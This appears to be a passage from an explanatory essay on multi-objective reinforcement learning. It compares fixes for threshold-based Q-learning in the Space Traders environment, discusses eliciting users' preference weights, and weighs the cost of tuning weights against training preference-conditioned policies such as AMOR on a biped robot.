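*Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (Ding, 2022) tested possible fixes on Space Traders, and *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) gives the detailed results. Each method had 20 runs of 20,000 trips. The table shows how many runs ended with the best fixed plan when the learning rate was constant and when it shrank to zero.

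| Method | Constant rate | Shrinking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard multi-objective Q-learning | 1 | 0 |
| A penalty of −1 for losing the ship | 10 | 20 |
| Statistics from all trips, including lost ships | 15 | 20 |
| Committing to a whole plan at the start | 14 | 20 |

Each repair has a weakness. The penalty stopped working when Ding and colleagues added an intermediate stop to the direct outward route, and none of the 20 runs found the best plan. The method that uses statistics from all trips failed when they swapped the times of the two legs, because it kept choosing a plan that was now wrong. Committing to a whole plan is reliable once the noise is gone, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of states. Three routes and two planets give nine plans, and three actions in each of ten states would give 59,049.

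The shrinking learning rate matters because, with a hard threshold, a small error in an estimate can change which plan the agent prefers. With a constant rate, a few lucky trips in a row could push the estimate for a plan with an 81% success rate above 88%, and the agent would briefly prefer it. Shrinking the rate to zero removes this noise but also ends learning, and an agent in a changing environment has to keep learning. A lifelong agent with a hard threshold may therefore keep switching plans because of chance alone.

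In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) found a similar sensitivity to overestimated returns, a common fault of Q-learning. When they added the same error to every estimate in a version of Deep Sea Treasure, the choices made with a weighted sum never changed, because every option gained equally. With a threshold, even a tiny error caused many wrong choices, and larger errors made almost all of them wrong. When the errors differed between options, the weighted sum's choices got worse too.

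An agent that keeps its objectives separate and combines them with a weighted sum avoids these problems, which come from nonlinear utility functions. An owner who needs a threshold could use methods that adjust the whole policy directly, as Ding and colleagues suggest, although most of these methods produce policies that randomise.

### Who supplies the preferences

Park and Sung observe that researchers have studied how to find out what users want far less than they have studied learning algorithms, and usually assume that someone will supply the weights. As an exception, they mention Zintgraf and colleagues (2018), who inferred users' preferences by asking them to compare pairs of options from the Pareto front.

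People can compare two options more easily than they can state weights. If the warehouse owner prefers careful mode (0, 10) to fast mode (10, 0), the weight on deliveries must be below 0.5. With suitable options to compare, each further answer could halve the remaining range, so ten consistent answers would determine the weight to within 0.001. But 16 objectives have 15 independent weights, and ten questions for each would make 150, more than most owners would answer carefully.

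The answers can also show that no weights fit the owner's preferences. For example, no weighted sum ranks balanced mode above both other modes, so none fits an owner who prefers it. Asking more questions won't resolve this, because the owner's utility function isn't a weighted sum. A system that only looked for the best-fitting weights would hide the problem.

Wrong weights can do a lot of harm even when the form is right. If the owner's true weights are 0.4 for deliveries and 0.6 for safety, but the robot has them reversed, it works in fast mode, which is worth 4 a day to the owner instead of 6. With a preference-conditioned policy, the owner can correct the weights as soon as they notice the mistake. Correcting them doesn't undo a collision, though, and the same policy makes it easier for a hurried manager to turn safety down.

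Alegre and colleagues also automated the choice of AMOR's weights by training a second policy to adjust them from moment to moment. They still had to choose that policy's goal, and they rewarded it for movements that looked like the human recordings. This reduced the average error in joint angles from 10.02 to 9.55 degrees compared with equal weights.

### The cost of tuning a single reward

Defenders of separate objectives reply that using a weighted sum also takes extra computation, because designers search for good weights by retraining the agent each time they change them. Work on multi-task learning supports them on this point. *AutoScale* (2025) reports that weighted sums perform as well as specialised optimisers or better in many studies, but describes finding good weights efficiently as a major open challenge. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* likewise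 found that tuning the weights is key to the best performance, and that the search gets larger as tasks are added.

AMOR (Alegre et al.) provides a direct measurement for a double pirouette on a real two-legged robot. Training the preference-conditioned policy took about five days, and finding weights for the pirouette took about one more day of experiments on the robot. No single set of weights was enough, because the robot needed a high weight on speed at the start, to build up rotation, and a higher weight on smoothness at the end. AMOR concludes that retraining for every adjustment would have been infeasible.

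The comparison slightly favours AMOR, because a run with fixed weights converges faster than the five-day run. If it took half as long, two attempts would take five days, less than AMOR's six, but three would take seven and a half. A single reward therefore suits a designer who expects to get the weights right on the first or second attempt, and training for a range of weights suits one who expects to need several. The comparison covers one movement on one robot, and faster simulators would change the calculation. If retraining takes minutes, a designer can make dozens of attempts.

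Retraining in simulation helps less when the simulator is inaccurate. Alegre and colleagues found that their robot shook more in reality than in simulation, and they reduced the shaking by raising the weight on smoothness while the robot ran. A warehouse owner might similarly discover after a year that a robot passes too close to people. With a fixed weighted sum, the robot would have to relearn its behaviour among those people, or stop work while someone retrains it elsewhere.
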